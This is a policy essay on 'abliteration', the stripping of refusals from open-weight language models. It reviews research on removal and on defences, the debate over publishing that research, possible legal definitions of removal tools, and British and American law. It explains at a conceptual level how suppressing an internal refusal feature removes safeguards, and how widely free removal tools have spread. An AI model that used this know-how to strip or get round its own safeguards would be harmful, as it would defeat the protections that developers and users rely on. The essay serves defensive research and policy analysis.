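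Some research needs a stripped model before work on a defence can begin. *Fool's Gold* (2026) tests a defence meant to deceive whoever strips a model. Before training the defence, the researchers confirmed that stripped models, either publicly available or their own, gave accurate harmful answers. If a stripped model had already been producing nonsense, the defence would have seemed to work without doing anything.

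### Fixing needless refusals and studying refusal

The analysis behind abliteration can also make models more useful to honest people. Muhamed and colleagues found that their defence made the Llama model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. They located an internal feature linked to these mistaken refusals and suppressed it, much as abliteration suppresses refusal in general. The model then answered 99 per cent of such requests, up from 92 per cent with the defence alone and 95 per cent for the original model.

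The repair may have removed some protection, since the removal tool's success rate rose from 18 to 22 per cent. This is also a single result, from 250 test requests. But a developer could make this kind of repair without a removal tool or a stripped model. The developer would need the published findings and software that can alter a model's internal workings.

Researchers who study how refusal arises also need tools that can strip safety behaviors. To show that an internal feature causes refusal and doesn't just accompany it, they have to suppress the feature, which gives them a stripped model while the experiment runs.

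Kuo and colleagues looked inside a small abliterated model as it processed 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The harmful requests it answered had come to resemble harmless ones internally. It refused all the harmful requests that still looked distinct, and several that didn't. The researchers suggest that refusal depends heavily on a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If so, defenders might do better to protect that ability than the refusal itself. The researchers needed a stripped model to learn this but didn't need to share it with anyone.

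### The dispute over publishing

Computer-security researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the developer time to fix them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers not to assume that this practice would suit their field. OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, and other groups used arguments from computer security to defend publishing similar models.

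Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publishing helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and wouldn't have got it anyway. It helps defenders only if there is a workable fix that they can spread. Software flaws can often be fixed this way, because a maker can write a patch within weeks and send it to users online. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which are much harder to change. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no patch will stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, though they did not count the other benefits of open science.

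This argument doesn't apply directly to a model's refusals, because they aren't a social habit. Another of their examples fits better. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. Some locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete fix was to replace master-key systems by hand worldwide. An open-weight model has the same problem, because releasing a stronger version doesn't change the copies people already have.

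In their ethics statement, Brugere and colleagues argue for openness. They admit that a list of failed defences has some value to an attacker choosing a target, but argue that keeping the failures secret would have left developers relying on defences that don't work. They add that removal tools were already easy to get, so their paper measures a threat that already existed.

Shevlane and Dafoe answered that last point. If every researcher reasons that one more paper makes little difference, the whole field publishes everything, so they thought researchers should ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make. This objection is stronger against the 2024 finding, which was published with the argument that the method only marginally lowered the bar, than against a paper that mostly tests defences.

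Marius argues on the forum LessWrong that interpretability in general favours defenders. He compares it to research on walls, which helps defenders more than attackers, and contrasts it with research into what viruses can do. But the harm he considers is faster progress in AI, not people removing refusals. He also thinks research that explains one specific phenomenon very well may give defenders almost no advantage, and the refusal finding looks like that kind of research. He suggests sharing risky results with a select group.

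### What happened after the 2024 finding

Attackers soon had packaged removal tools, much as Shevlane and Dafoe had predicted. They wrote that even a paper without code often leads to work that makes its findings easier to apply. Muhamed and colleagues cite an audit that counted more than 8,600 publicly available models with altered safety behaviour and tens of millions of downloads. Not all of these models are abliterated, and a download doesn't mean misuse, but the practice has spread widely.

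Defenders responded quickly too. Later in 2024, researchers published ReFAT, which trains a model to keep refusing even when someone suppresses the feature behind refusal. Others tried spreading refusal across more of a model's response, hiding the feature or planting decoys. ReFAT has since had more outside tests than most of these defences. It was one of the two older defences that failed against the removal tool in Muhamed and colleagues' tests. In Brugere and colleagues' comparison, five of the eight models scored lower with ReFAT than with no defence.

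Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared developers' older and newer releases in November 2026 and found that safety behaviors were not uniformly harder to strip from the newer ones.

So far, openness about refusal has helped attackers more than defenders. Attackers have working software, while defenders have prototypes that make attacks harder for a while. Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion fits this case, though not for the reason they stressed.

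Secrecy would not necessarily have worked better, since retraining would have defeated the refusals anyway. Openness taught defenders how fragile refusals are. That knowledge is useful mainly before a release, when a developer can still keep the weights private or take dangerous material out of the training data. A regulator would also need it if it wanted to require that a model's refusals resist removal before the model is released. The value of that openness therefore depends on whether developers and governments act on what they learn.

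The dispute is also about how much to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe described a range from basic results through code to trained models and easy-to-use tools. Withholding only the finished tools would hamper the least skilled attackers while leaving most defensive research possible. However, defenders sometimes need the finished tools too, as Muhamed and colleagues' results show. Developers could share them privately with people who test defences, but this would not restrict tools that are already public.

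Researchers have not settled on a common practice:

- Dombrowski and colleagues published software that removes refusals, but not answers to their questions about weapons.
- Hossain and colleagues published their attacks as part of a testing kit.
- Muhamed and colleagues published their defence and the code for testing it, but no stripped models.
- Brugere and colleagues kept all their altered models inside the bank.

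### Who would bear the cost of licensing

Nobody has measured what this research would lose under a licensing rule, but the researchers' affiliations give some idea of who would be affected. Muhamed, Kuo and their co-authors are mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, and Dombrowski's team is at a nonprofit. Hossain's co-authors work at universities and research institutes in Canada, the United States, Switzerland and Germany, and at FAR.AI. Apart from the bank, none of these is a large company, and none is a leading developer of open-weight models.

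A licence application takes about the same effort whoever files it, so it burdens small teams most. If the paperwork takes 40 hours a year, it uses 2 per cent of one student's working year but only 0.04 per cent of a 50-person team's. A large laboratory also has lawyers who already deal with export rules. And it can measure dangerous abilities on a version of its own model that it hasn't yet trained to refuse, while outsiders don't have such a version.

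Waiting for a licence could harm defensive research more than the paperwork would. Muhamed and colleagues released their defence in September 2026, too late for Brugere and colleagues to include it in a comparison that appeared in November. In a field that moves this fast, a researcher who waited three months for a licence might test a defence that others had already replaced.

Students and independent researchers would have the most reason to give up. They often have no compliance office to ask, and the student who withheld his exploits in 2015 did so because of rules that may not have covered them. Muhamed's work had support from a doctoral fellowship and two programmes that train newcomers to AI safety research. People at that stage can easily choose another topic, and nobody would record the research they dropped.

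The effect on foreign collaborators depends largely on the form of the control. If a control on stripped models kept the American exemption for published material, a researcher in Berkeley could post a stripped model publicly without a licence, but might need a licence to send it privately to a colleague in Zurich. The rule would then discourage the limited sharing that Marius recommends. A criminal offence of supplying tools could instead encourage limited sharing, because British prosecutors already look more favourably on supplying tools to a closed list of professionals than on posting them on an open web page.

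A licence exception like ACE would spare most work with friendly countries, though researchers would still have to work out whether it applied.

An exemption for research would reduce all these losses, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a researcher. Limiting it to recognised institutions would be simple to administer and suit large laboratories and universities, but it would leave out independent researchers, much as Britain's planned legal defence would reportedly leave out most people who work in security.

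## Could a law separate removal tools from ordinary interpretability research?

A law on removal tools could fairly easily exclude published findings and general analysis libraries. Excluding the tools that researchers use to test safeguards would be much harder, because those tools also strip refusals. A definition based on what software does would cover these research tools along with the removal tools. Defining the tools by criminal purpose would avoid that, but would probably miss most removal tools as well. Britain has banned AI tools for making two kinds of sexual image, but a similar ban on removal tools would affect far more lawful use, because most answers from a stripped model are legal.

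### Four definitions

Each of these definitions borrows an approach from existing law on hacking tools or exports. They are illustrations, and none comes from a government proposal.

- Function: software specially designed to produce stripped models. A stripped model is an AI model that somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses requests its developer trained it to refuse.
- Purpose: anything that somebody made or adapted mainly to help people get an AI model's assistance with serious crime.
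- Intent: anything that a person makes, obtains, uses or supplies, intending it to help somebody get an AI model's assistance with serious crime.
- End use: a removal tool, a stripped model or access to one, if the supplier knows or has reason to know that the recipient will use it for serious crime, or if the recipient is on a government list.

The function definition is adapted from the 2013 Wassenaar text, which controlled software "specially designed" to generate intrusion software. The purpose definition resembles the German constitutional court's reading of section 202c. The intent definition resembles the parts of Britain's section 3A that require a criminal aim. The end-use definition resembles the limits on the American licence exception ACE.

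The table shows how the definitions apply to the five things a control could reach and to three cases. The first case is a toolkit like FAR.AI's, which strips a model's safety behaviors to measure its safety gap. The second is a method for reducing needless refusals, like the one Muhamed and colleagues used, which suppresses an internal feature. The third is a company that sells access to a stripped model for security testing. This case shares a row with hosted services because the company is one.

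| Does the definition cover it? | Function | Purpose | Intent | End use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published finding | No | No | Only with criminal intent | No |
| General analysis library | No | No | Only with criminal intent | No |
| Removal tool | Yes | Unclear | Only with criminal intent | For suspect or listed recipients; unclear if public |
| Stripped model | No | Unclear | Only with criminal intent | For suspect or listed recipients; unclear if public |
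| Hosted service selling access to a stripped model | No | Unclear | Only with criminal intent | For suspect or listed customers |
| Safety-gap toolkit | Yes | No | Only with criminal intent | For suspect or listed recipients; unclear if public |
| Method for reducing needless refusals | Unclear | No | Only with criminal intent | Unclear |

### What software does

The words "specially designed" exclude general libraries from the function definition. Researchers use TransformerLens, for example, to study many features of a model, and it wasn't specially designed to strip refusals. The definition also excludes published findings, because they aren't software. But copying the whole 2013 text would be a mistake, because it also controlled the know-how for developing intrusion software. A similar entry here could cover an unpublished explanation of how a model's refusals work if one researcher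 sent it to another abroad.

FAR.AI's toolkit includes software written to strip safety behaviors from models, so the function definition covers it. The Wassenaar members had a similar problem with sandboxes and mostly solved it in 2017 by deleting the verbs that covered them. The same fix wouldn't work here, because a safety-gap toolkit does the same thing to a model as a removal tool, and deleting "produce" would leave nothing to control.

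A drafter could instead exclude software for testing safeguards. But developers can use the free tool from the Financial Times investigation to test their own models, and its maker could list that use in the instructions. To keep that tool controlled, the exclusion would have to depend on something outside the software, such as whether the user keeps the stripped model private and deletes it after the test. A tool's publisher can't know in advance what users will do, so they couldn't know whether the exclusion applied.

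It is also unclear whether the definition covers a method for reducing needless refusals. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse all questions about growing dangerous bacteria, knowing that many will come from students, and somebody then alters it to answer the students. Because the developer trained the model to refuse those questions, the altered model seems to count as stripped, and the definition would cover software specially designed to make the change. Limiting the definition to refusals of "harmful requests" would protect the method, but a court or an official would then have to decide which requests are harmful.

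A regulator could make that decision in advance by writing a test. It might keep a set of 1,000 harmful requests and count a model as stripped if it answers more than half of those that the original refused. If the original refused 950, an altered model that answers 900 of them would count as stripped, but one that answers only 20 would not. The wide safety gaps that FAR.AI measured suggest many models would fall clearly on one side of the line.

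The test would need a separate limit for each dangerous subject. If only 50 of the 1,000 requests were about explosives, someone could remove every refusal on explosives and barely change the total number of refusals. The regulator would also have to keep the requests secret, or a toolmaker could leave only those refusals in place. But then researchers couldn't check for themselves whether their software was legal.

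The function definition inherits another weakness from the 2013 text, which left intrusion software itself uncontrolled. That made sense because spyware ends up on its victims' devices, but a stripped model ends up with the person who wants to use it. A law that copied the 2013 structure would therefore leave out the item a misuser needs most. Adding stripped models to the definition would be simple, but the control would then also apply to people who share them because they are tired of needless refusals.

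### What somebody made it for

A removal tool's immediate purpose is to strip refusals, but its maker may also have a further purpose in mind. A law that counted the immediate purpose would cover much the same software as the function definition, including FAR.AI's toolkit. The purpose definition above counts only serious crime as a purpose. That exempts the toolkit and the method for reducing needless refusals, but probably most removal tools as well, because their makers can say, often truthfully, that they wanted to help researchers or adults who dislike refusals.

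Prosecutors would have to find outward signs of a criminal purpose, as the German court required, and advertising would often be the best evidence. The definition probably covers a tool offered on a fraud forum with tips on scam calls, but probably not the same code posted on GitHub as research software.

A stranger might then post an unchanged copy of the GitHub version on the fraud forum. The stranger neither made nor adapted the tool, and its maker had no criminal purpose, so the definition doesn't cover the copy. A drafter could close this gap by counting the supplier's purpose as well as the maker's.

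The company selling access would have a good answer if it marketed its models for security work and kept a few refusals, like the Palo Alto startup, but not if it advertised the same models to fraudsters.

### What the user intends

The intent definition covers anything in the table, even the 2024 paper, but only if someone involved wants a crime to happen. Researchers would therefore have little to fear from it, and nobody would have to decide what counts as a removal tool.

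However, police would need evidence that somebody was planning a crime, and with that evidence they could often charge the person under existing law. A toolmaker who doesn't care about misuse would commit no offence.

Section 3A goes further because it also covers suppliers who believe misuse is likely. A law on removal tools with the same provision could cover FAR.AI, because anyone who posts such software publicly online has to expect that some stranger will misuse it.

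### Who receives it

The end-use definition can't stand alone, because the law must also define removal tools and stripped models. The version here relies on the function definition for that, so it is equally unclear about methods for reducing needless refusals. But it restricts only some recipients, so FAR.AI could send its toolkit to a university in Zurich without asking permission, as long as it had no reason to suspect the recipient.

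This approach suits a company that sells access to a stripped model, because the company can find out who its customers are and turn some away. It works badly for anything on a public website, where "reason to know" is as ambiguous as "likely" in section 3A. If knowing that some stranger will misuse a tool is enough, the law bans public posting; otherwise it doesn't restrict public posting, which is how removal tools and stripped models mostly spread. A drafter should specify which reading applies rather than leave it to a court.

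Combining the function and end-use definitions seems the most promising option when the supplier and recipient know each other. The law would list items by what they do, then let most people have them. The United States controls intrusion software in roughly this way. Such a law wouldn't separate FAR.AI's toolkit from a removal tool, but the distinction would matter less.

### Britain's ban on abuse-image generators

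The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is the nearest thing to an enacted precedent, and it mixes several of these approaches.

| Provision | What it does | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 72 | Bans making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator of child sexual abuse images | Five years in prison | Not in force in summer 2026 |
| Section 99 | Bans making, adapting or supplying a generator of fake intimate images | Three years in prison | In force since 29 June 2026 |
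| Section 111 | Lets ministers create a defence for authorised testers | A fine for breaking the conditions, if ministers choose | In force since 29 June 2026, but ministers must make regulations before anyone can use the defence |

Section 72 may have come into force since the summer. Ministers have been bringing the Act into force in stages, and offences covering some kinds of pornographic image took effect on 6 November, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026).

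Section 72 is mainly a purpose test, because it depends on what somebody made or adapted a thing for. A "thing" can be a program, information in electronic form or a service. The government added "service" while the bill was in the House of Lords. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, welcomed the change because modern AI is "not just a program sitting on a hard drive", as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records.

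AI-generated child abuse images were already illegal in Britain, but the models that offenders had adapted to make them were not. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders take an ordinary image model and train it on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child. Some sell the adapted models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, found a web page linking to models that featured the likenesses of 128 named victims. The government says that the new offence is aimed at these offenders and will not criminalise AI developers.

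Section 72 contains no exemption for developers, so their protection depends on the words "made or adapted for use". Those words should be enough to protect the developer of a general image model, who didn't make it for abuse. They also work well against offenders, because training a model on abuse images leaves strong evidence of purpose. Abliteration usually leaves no such evidence, because the altered model will answer both a novelist and a bomber, and nothing in the file shows which of them it was made for.

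Under the Act, people accused of the section 72 offence have several defences, which they must prove themselves:

- somebody sent them the generator unasked, and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time (this applies only to possession);
- they neither knew nor had cause to suspect that the thing they possessed or supplied was a generator;
- they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime;
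- they were doing official work for an intelligence agency or for Ofcom, the communications regulator.

An internet company that stores a generator for a user is also protected from liability if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. A university researcher testing a safeguard might rely on the defence for preventing crime, but would have to prove that it applies. The defence also covers only the generator, so older laws could still apply to any images the test produced.

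### The reasonable-person test

Section 99 deals with "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of real people. Under the Act, someone makes or supplies a thing for that use if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think so, so prosecutors don't have to prove what the maker privately intended. If an app takes a photograph of a clothed woman and returns an image of her naked, its maker can't avoid liability by writing "for artistic use only" in the terms of service.

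The offence is about five months old, so courts have had little time to show how they will apply the test. On 15 October, the Home Office gave the police ten pages of guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

The test would help less with removal tools. A reasonable person would agree that the maker of such a tool supplied it for stripping refusals. But reasonable people disagree about whether stripping refusals amounts to helping criminals, even when they know all the facts.

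Section 99 is still the more useful precedent for a dual-use tool because its definition of a generator would cover even a tool for making fake intimate images of consenting adults. The tool's maker would have a defence only if they proved that they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making images without consent. Parliament was therefore willing to restrict a tool with some lawful uses and to make the supplier responsible for preventing the unlawful ones.

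A hosted service could meet a similar duty for stripped models by checking its customers, filtering some answers and closing the accounts of people who ask for help with crimes. The publisher of a free removal tool can do none of this once somebody has downloaded it. He might argue that he took every step open to him, but a prosecutor would reply that he could have chosen not to publish. If the court agreed with the prosecutor, the duty would amount to a ban on public posting, and FAR.AI would have to vet people before giving them its toolkit.

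The House of Lords also wanted to make it an offence to possess a nudification tool, but the government disagreed. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, argued in April 2026 that the offence would make no meaningful difference, partly because people use many of the tools online without possessing them (Westminster Brief, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). Her argument doesn't apply to stripped models, because people often download them. A possession offence would cover those users, but most of them might have done nothing worse than ask a model for a violent short story.

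### Authorised testers

Before the Act, British law hindered testing whether an AI model could produce abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that a tester who produced one, even by accident, might have committed a serious crime. The Home Office agreed in its *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (2025), writing that developers couldn't find out when their safeguards failed or check whether a repair had worked.

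This is better evidence of harm to defensive work than most predictions about hacking-tool laws, because the government itself concluded that its law was blocking safety tests. That law banned images rather than tools, but a ban on stripped models could have a similar effect, since researchers have to make a stripped model to test whether a safeguard resists removal.

The original bill would have let ministers authorise tests for abuse images only. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister in charge of the bill in the Lords, set out a wider power in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). It also covers extreme pornography, intimate images and advice on grooming children. Authorised testers may investigate whether somebody made a technology to produce illegal material, and whether an ordinary technology could produce it. They can therefore examine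 a mainstream chatbot as well as a model that an offender has adapted.

Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, make it a crime for a tester to break them, withdraw the authorisation, and charge fees to cover the cost of running the scheme. Parliament has to approve the regulations but not each tester, because the Home Office wanted ministers to be able to authorise new testers quickly. The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), lists AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of possible testers. The government also promises a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and support the researchers' wellbeing.

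The Act does not fully protect even these testers. Its list of offences the defence can cover includes creating a fake intimate image, but not making or supplying a generator under section 99. Someone who turned a model into such a generator for a test would have to argue that a reasonable person would see it differently, or rely on another defence. Ministers can add offences to the list.

A government could set up a similar scheme for removal tools. It would suit large developers, and perhaps FAR.AI, but the fees and conditions would burden students and small teams most, as licensing would. Strict authorisation makes sense for abuse images because few people need to produce them and the images can harm real children. Many more people study refusal, and most of their stripped models' output is legal.

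### Would a similar ban work for refusal removal?

Section 72 applies to tools for making something that is illegal almost regardless of who makes it or why. Only testers and investigators have a lawful use for an abuse-image generator, so banning one deprives the public of very little. The balance is different for a removal tool. If, hypothetically, 10 in every 1,000 users of stripped models wanted help with a crime, banning the models would also affect the other 990.

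Some text is illegal in Britain too. Possessing advice on sexually abusing children is already a crime, and the Act extends this to advice on creating abuse images. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, which could well include bomb-making instructions, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. A stripped model can produce both kinds of text. But it can also explain how a historical poison worked or write a convincing villain, and its owner may never ask it for anything illegal.

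Parliament treated general-purpose AI differently from purpose-built generators. Lord Clement-Jones complained that the bill was "silent on general-purpose models" that people could easily manipulate into making the same images. He wanted providers to be required to check for this before release. The government decided instead to take a power to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act, which already requires internet services to deal with illegal content. Jones told the Commons that chatbots such as Grok would have to remove illegal intimate images or face enforcement by Ofcom. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot would therefore have duties about the chatbot's output, but would not commit a crime merely because someone could misuse it.

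A stripped language model is more like a general-purpose chatbot than an abuse-image generator, since it will attempt almost anything. Parliament's approach to chatbots would work for a hosted service, whose provider can carry out the duties, but nobody can carry them out for a model on a laptop.

A law that followed section 72 closely could ban models adapted to give one kind of dangerous help, such as models retrained on material about making biological weapons. The retraining would be evidence of purpose, as retraining on abuse images is. Interpretability researchers would rarely have reason to worry, though people testing safeguards against retraining would need a defence. But the law would not cover most abliterated models, because their makers removed refusals on many subjects at once.

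## Could a control be enforced once code and weights are public?

A government could probably shut down a company that sells access to a stripped model. It could also make free removal tools and stripped models harder to find, because a few websites host most of them. But it couldn't recall the copies people have already downloaded. American export rules currently exempt anything the public can freely get, and a rule that ended this exemption for removal tools would face a court challenge over whether code is speech.

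### The exemption for published material

American dual-use controls apply only to items "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, software and know-how are no longer subject to the regulations once someone has made them public without restricting further distribution, for example by posting them on an open website.

With a few exceptions, the exemption doesn't depend on how dangerous the material is. A removal tool on GitHub probably qualifies, as does a stripped model on Hugging Face if anyone may download and share it. Adding removal tools to the control list wouldn't change this, because the list applies only to items the regulations cover.

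A second exemption covers fundamental research. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A university team can therefore discuss an unfinished paper on refusal with colleagues abroad.

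The exemption covers only what the team publishes. If it publishes a paper but withholds the code because it judges the code too dangerous to post, the code is subject to the rules. Researchers could therefore need a licence to share a listed tool privately with one colleague abroad, but not to post it for everyone.

If researchers voluntarily let the US government review their work before releasing it, BIS still treats the work as intended for publication, provided they release it in line with the review. This wouldn't help a team that doesn't want to publish its code.

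Researchers have little reason to worry about dual-use controls for now. An item can be subject to the rules without needing a licence, and no entry on the control list mentions tools that remove safety behaviors.

BIS could narrow the exemption, as it has done twice before. Published encryption software stays under the rules unless it meets certain conditions. Files for making a gun, or its frame or receiver, also stay under the rules if they are posted online ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. The gun exception is the better model for removal tools because it covers files a machine can use directly, not general explanations of how guns work. A similar exception could cover ready-to-run removal tools without covering the 2024 paper.

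The rules also cover some activities by Americans, wherever they are, that relate to the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. An American who helped a foreign weapons programme could therefore break the rules even if all the software involved was public. This is useful against a few very dangerous people, but it doesn't restrict the tools.

### The encryption cases

If BIS made an exception for removal tools, people would need a licence to post one online. The United States had a similar rule for encryption software in the 1990s. It counted posting a program on the internet as an export unless the person posting it took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. Two professors challenged the rule in court.

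As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein invented an encryption method. He described it in a paper, two short programs and a set of English instructions. He sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of them, though it later dropped this requirement for the paper.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three appeal judges ruled for Bernstein. Source code is a program in the form that programmers write and read. Cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, so the judges held that it was expression protected by the First Amendment. Requiring a licence before publication is a "prior restraint", which American courts rarely allow without strict safeguards.

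The encryption rules had very weak safeguards for applicants. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants couldn't challenge a refusal in court.

The government argued that code was different from other writing because it makes a computer do something. The majority rejected the idea that "one drop" of function removes all protection, but kept its ruling narrow. It said that much software surely isn't expressive, and it left open the status of object code, the version of a program that a computer runs directly. Bernstein's program was also incomplete and couldn't encrypt anything by itself, which made it easier to see as an explanation of an idea.

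Judge Nelson disagreed with the majority. He thought exporting encryption code was more like conduct than speech, because most people who obtain the code want to use it and have no interest in discussing it. One of the judges in the majority accepted that this view had some merit. Nelson's description seems to fit most people who download a removal tool even better.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion later in 1999 because it had agreed to rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back. In 2003 the trial judge ended the case because Bernstein lacked standing to sue. The opinion is still a good guide to the arguments, but it isn't binding law.

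Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Commerce Department officials told him that he could freely export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but would need a licence to export it electronically if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. Under that ruling, courts consider what the code does at the next stage, when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

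At that stage the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce the harm "in a direct and material way". National security can outweigh free speech, but the judges didn't decide whether it did for encryption, because the evidence before them was inconclusive and the rules had just changed. They sent the case back to the lower court.

A control on removal tools could have trouble passing this test. The government would have to show how much misuse the control prevents, which depends heavily on how many people would switch to a substitute, and nobody has measured that. The government would have a better case on explosives than on hacking, because most ordinary models refuse to discuss explosives.

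### What the courts haven't settled

*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes a newer case, over a 2018 New Jersey law that made it a crime to give computer code for 3D-printing a gun to anyone except licensed manufacturers. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes gun designs, challenged the law together with a gun-rights group.

Defense Distributed lost its challenge to New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files in February 2026, in the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the judges accepted that code can be protected speech but found that the company hadn't given enough facts to show that its own code was expressive. Knapp (2026) reports in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* that the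 court refused a rehearing in April.

In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case and decide whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates something, or only code with further signs of expressiveness. They say the appeals courts now disagree on this.

The Third Circuit's approach would treat research papers, removal tools and stripped models differently. A scientific paper on refusal is plainly speech. The source code of a removal tool has a reasonable claim to be speech because other programmers read it and learn from it, though its author might have to prove that. A stripped model has a weaker claim because it consists of billions of numbers that nobody reads. That makes it closer to object code, whose status the Ninth Circuit left open. None of these courts considered model weights, but if judges followed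 this reasoning, the stripped model would be the easiest of the three to restrict, and it is also what a misuser needs most.

The form of the law also matters because the Ninth Circuit objected to licensing before publication. New Jersey's law avoids that objection because it doesn't require a license for each file and instead punishes people afterwards. Other countries aren't bound by the First Amendment, but American law has a large effect on what stays online because GitHub and Hugging Face are American companies.

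### How far the tools have spread

In May 2026, the Financial Times used a free tool to strip the safety guardrails from a Meta model in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The tool has spread widely. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times' reprint of the story, quotes the tool's author as saying that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and had downloaded those models 13 million times. He had also stripped a new Google model within 90 minutes of its release.

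These figures come from the author, who has an interest in his tool looking popular. They can also overstate the number of users, since one person may download the same file several times and automated systems download files too. But a recall is hopeless even if the total is far too high. If people kept only one download in 100, 130,000 copies would still be on computers that no regulator can list.

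The 90 minutes may matter more for future policy, because a government that deleted every stripped model today would face the same problem after the next release.

GitHub allows code that people could misuse if the code is also valuable for education and defence, but it told the newspaper that it bans content that "directly supports unlawful active attacks or malware campaigns". The policy therefore depends mostly on whether the code is part of a current attack, and a removal tool offered as research software isn't.

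GitHub's reasoning applies better to ordinary hacking code than to removal tools, because a developer can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Google told the newspaper that refusal removal is a known problem for all open models and that it tests its models before release. The tests by Muhamed and colleagues showed that defenders still benefit from having the tools on GitHub.

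### Whom a government could order to act

The table shows who could receive an order about each of the five things a control might cover.

| Object | Who could receive an order | What the order could require | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published finding | Authors, journals, websites that host papers | Withdraw a paper, or submit future ones for review | Existing copies, and everyone who has read them |
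| General analysis library | Maintainers, code-hosting sites | Remove functions that alter a model | Ordinary programming packages that can do the same |
| Removal tool | Its author, code-hosting sites | Delete the code and stop updating it | Downloaded copies, and websites abroad |
| Stripped model | Uploaders, model-sharing sites | Delete the files and block new uploads | Copies on people's own computers |
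| Hosted service | The company and its suppliers | Stop selling, check customers or filter answers | Services abroad, and customers who can run the model themselves |

Orders covering findings and analysis libraries would do the most damage to research for the least benefit. The 2024 finding is already widely known, and a programmer who lost access to one library could do much the same work with standard packages.

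An order against a removal tool could have some effect. GitHub could delete the tool quickly and search for copies that other users had posted. Even an author in another country would lose the site where most of his users find him. Removal tools also need some upkeep, because developers keep changing how their models are built. If the author stopped work and nobody replaced him, the tool might eventually fail on new models. But the code is public, so somebody else could take it over without using their real name.

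Uploaders of stripped models are harder to deal with, because there are many of them and European law mostly doesn't treat them as developers. Gomes (2026) explains in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that European Commission guidelines give a developer's duties to someone who modifies a general-purpose model only if the change is significant. Removing safeguards takes too little computing to count as significant. Gomes also notes that Europe's revised product liability law applies to those who deploy modified models. He thinks liability is effective against commercial firms but largely fails to reach non-commercial misuse, so an anonymous hobbyist would have little to fear from it.

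### The company selling a stripped model

The Palo Alto startup is the easiest target for enforcement. On 31 August 2026, it began selling access to a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 stripped of its safety behaviors.

The startup argues that defenders need the same abilities as attackers. It also claims on its website that stripping leaves the rest of the original model unchanged. That is doubtful as a general claim, because Fafuła found that two other stripped models had become more optimistic. Nobody seems to have run the same test on this one.

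Gizmodo called it reckless to address needless refusals by removing safeguards altogether. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, predicted a "grey market" of companies selling stripped versions of other developers' models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that American technology was helping people build and run such models. When the service launched, no federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards. The government had recently introduced voluntary safety checks for new models but exempted open-source ones.

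The critics' case grew stronger a month later, when Anthropic published tests of the original GLM-5.3. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known Chrome flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided was too dangerous to release publicly, did so in 56. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 per cent and Mythos Preview on 6 per cent, while GLM-5.3's predecessor scored zero. In another test, a researcher left GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, and it found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

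Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has some interest in presenting open models as dangerous. But the results also show a rival's free model nearly matching one of Anthropic's, which doesn't help Anthropic promote its own models.

According to Vonk, somebody could remove GLM-5.3's safeguards for about $1,200. At that price, closing the startup would probably deter a teenager with a grudge, but a ransomware gang would pay and rent the powerful computers it needed. Once somebody posts a free copy without the safeguards, users would need only the hardware.

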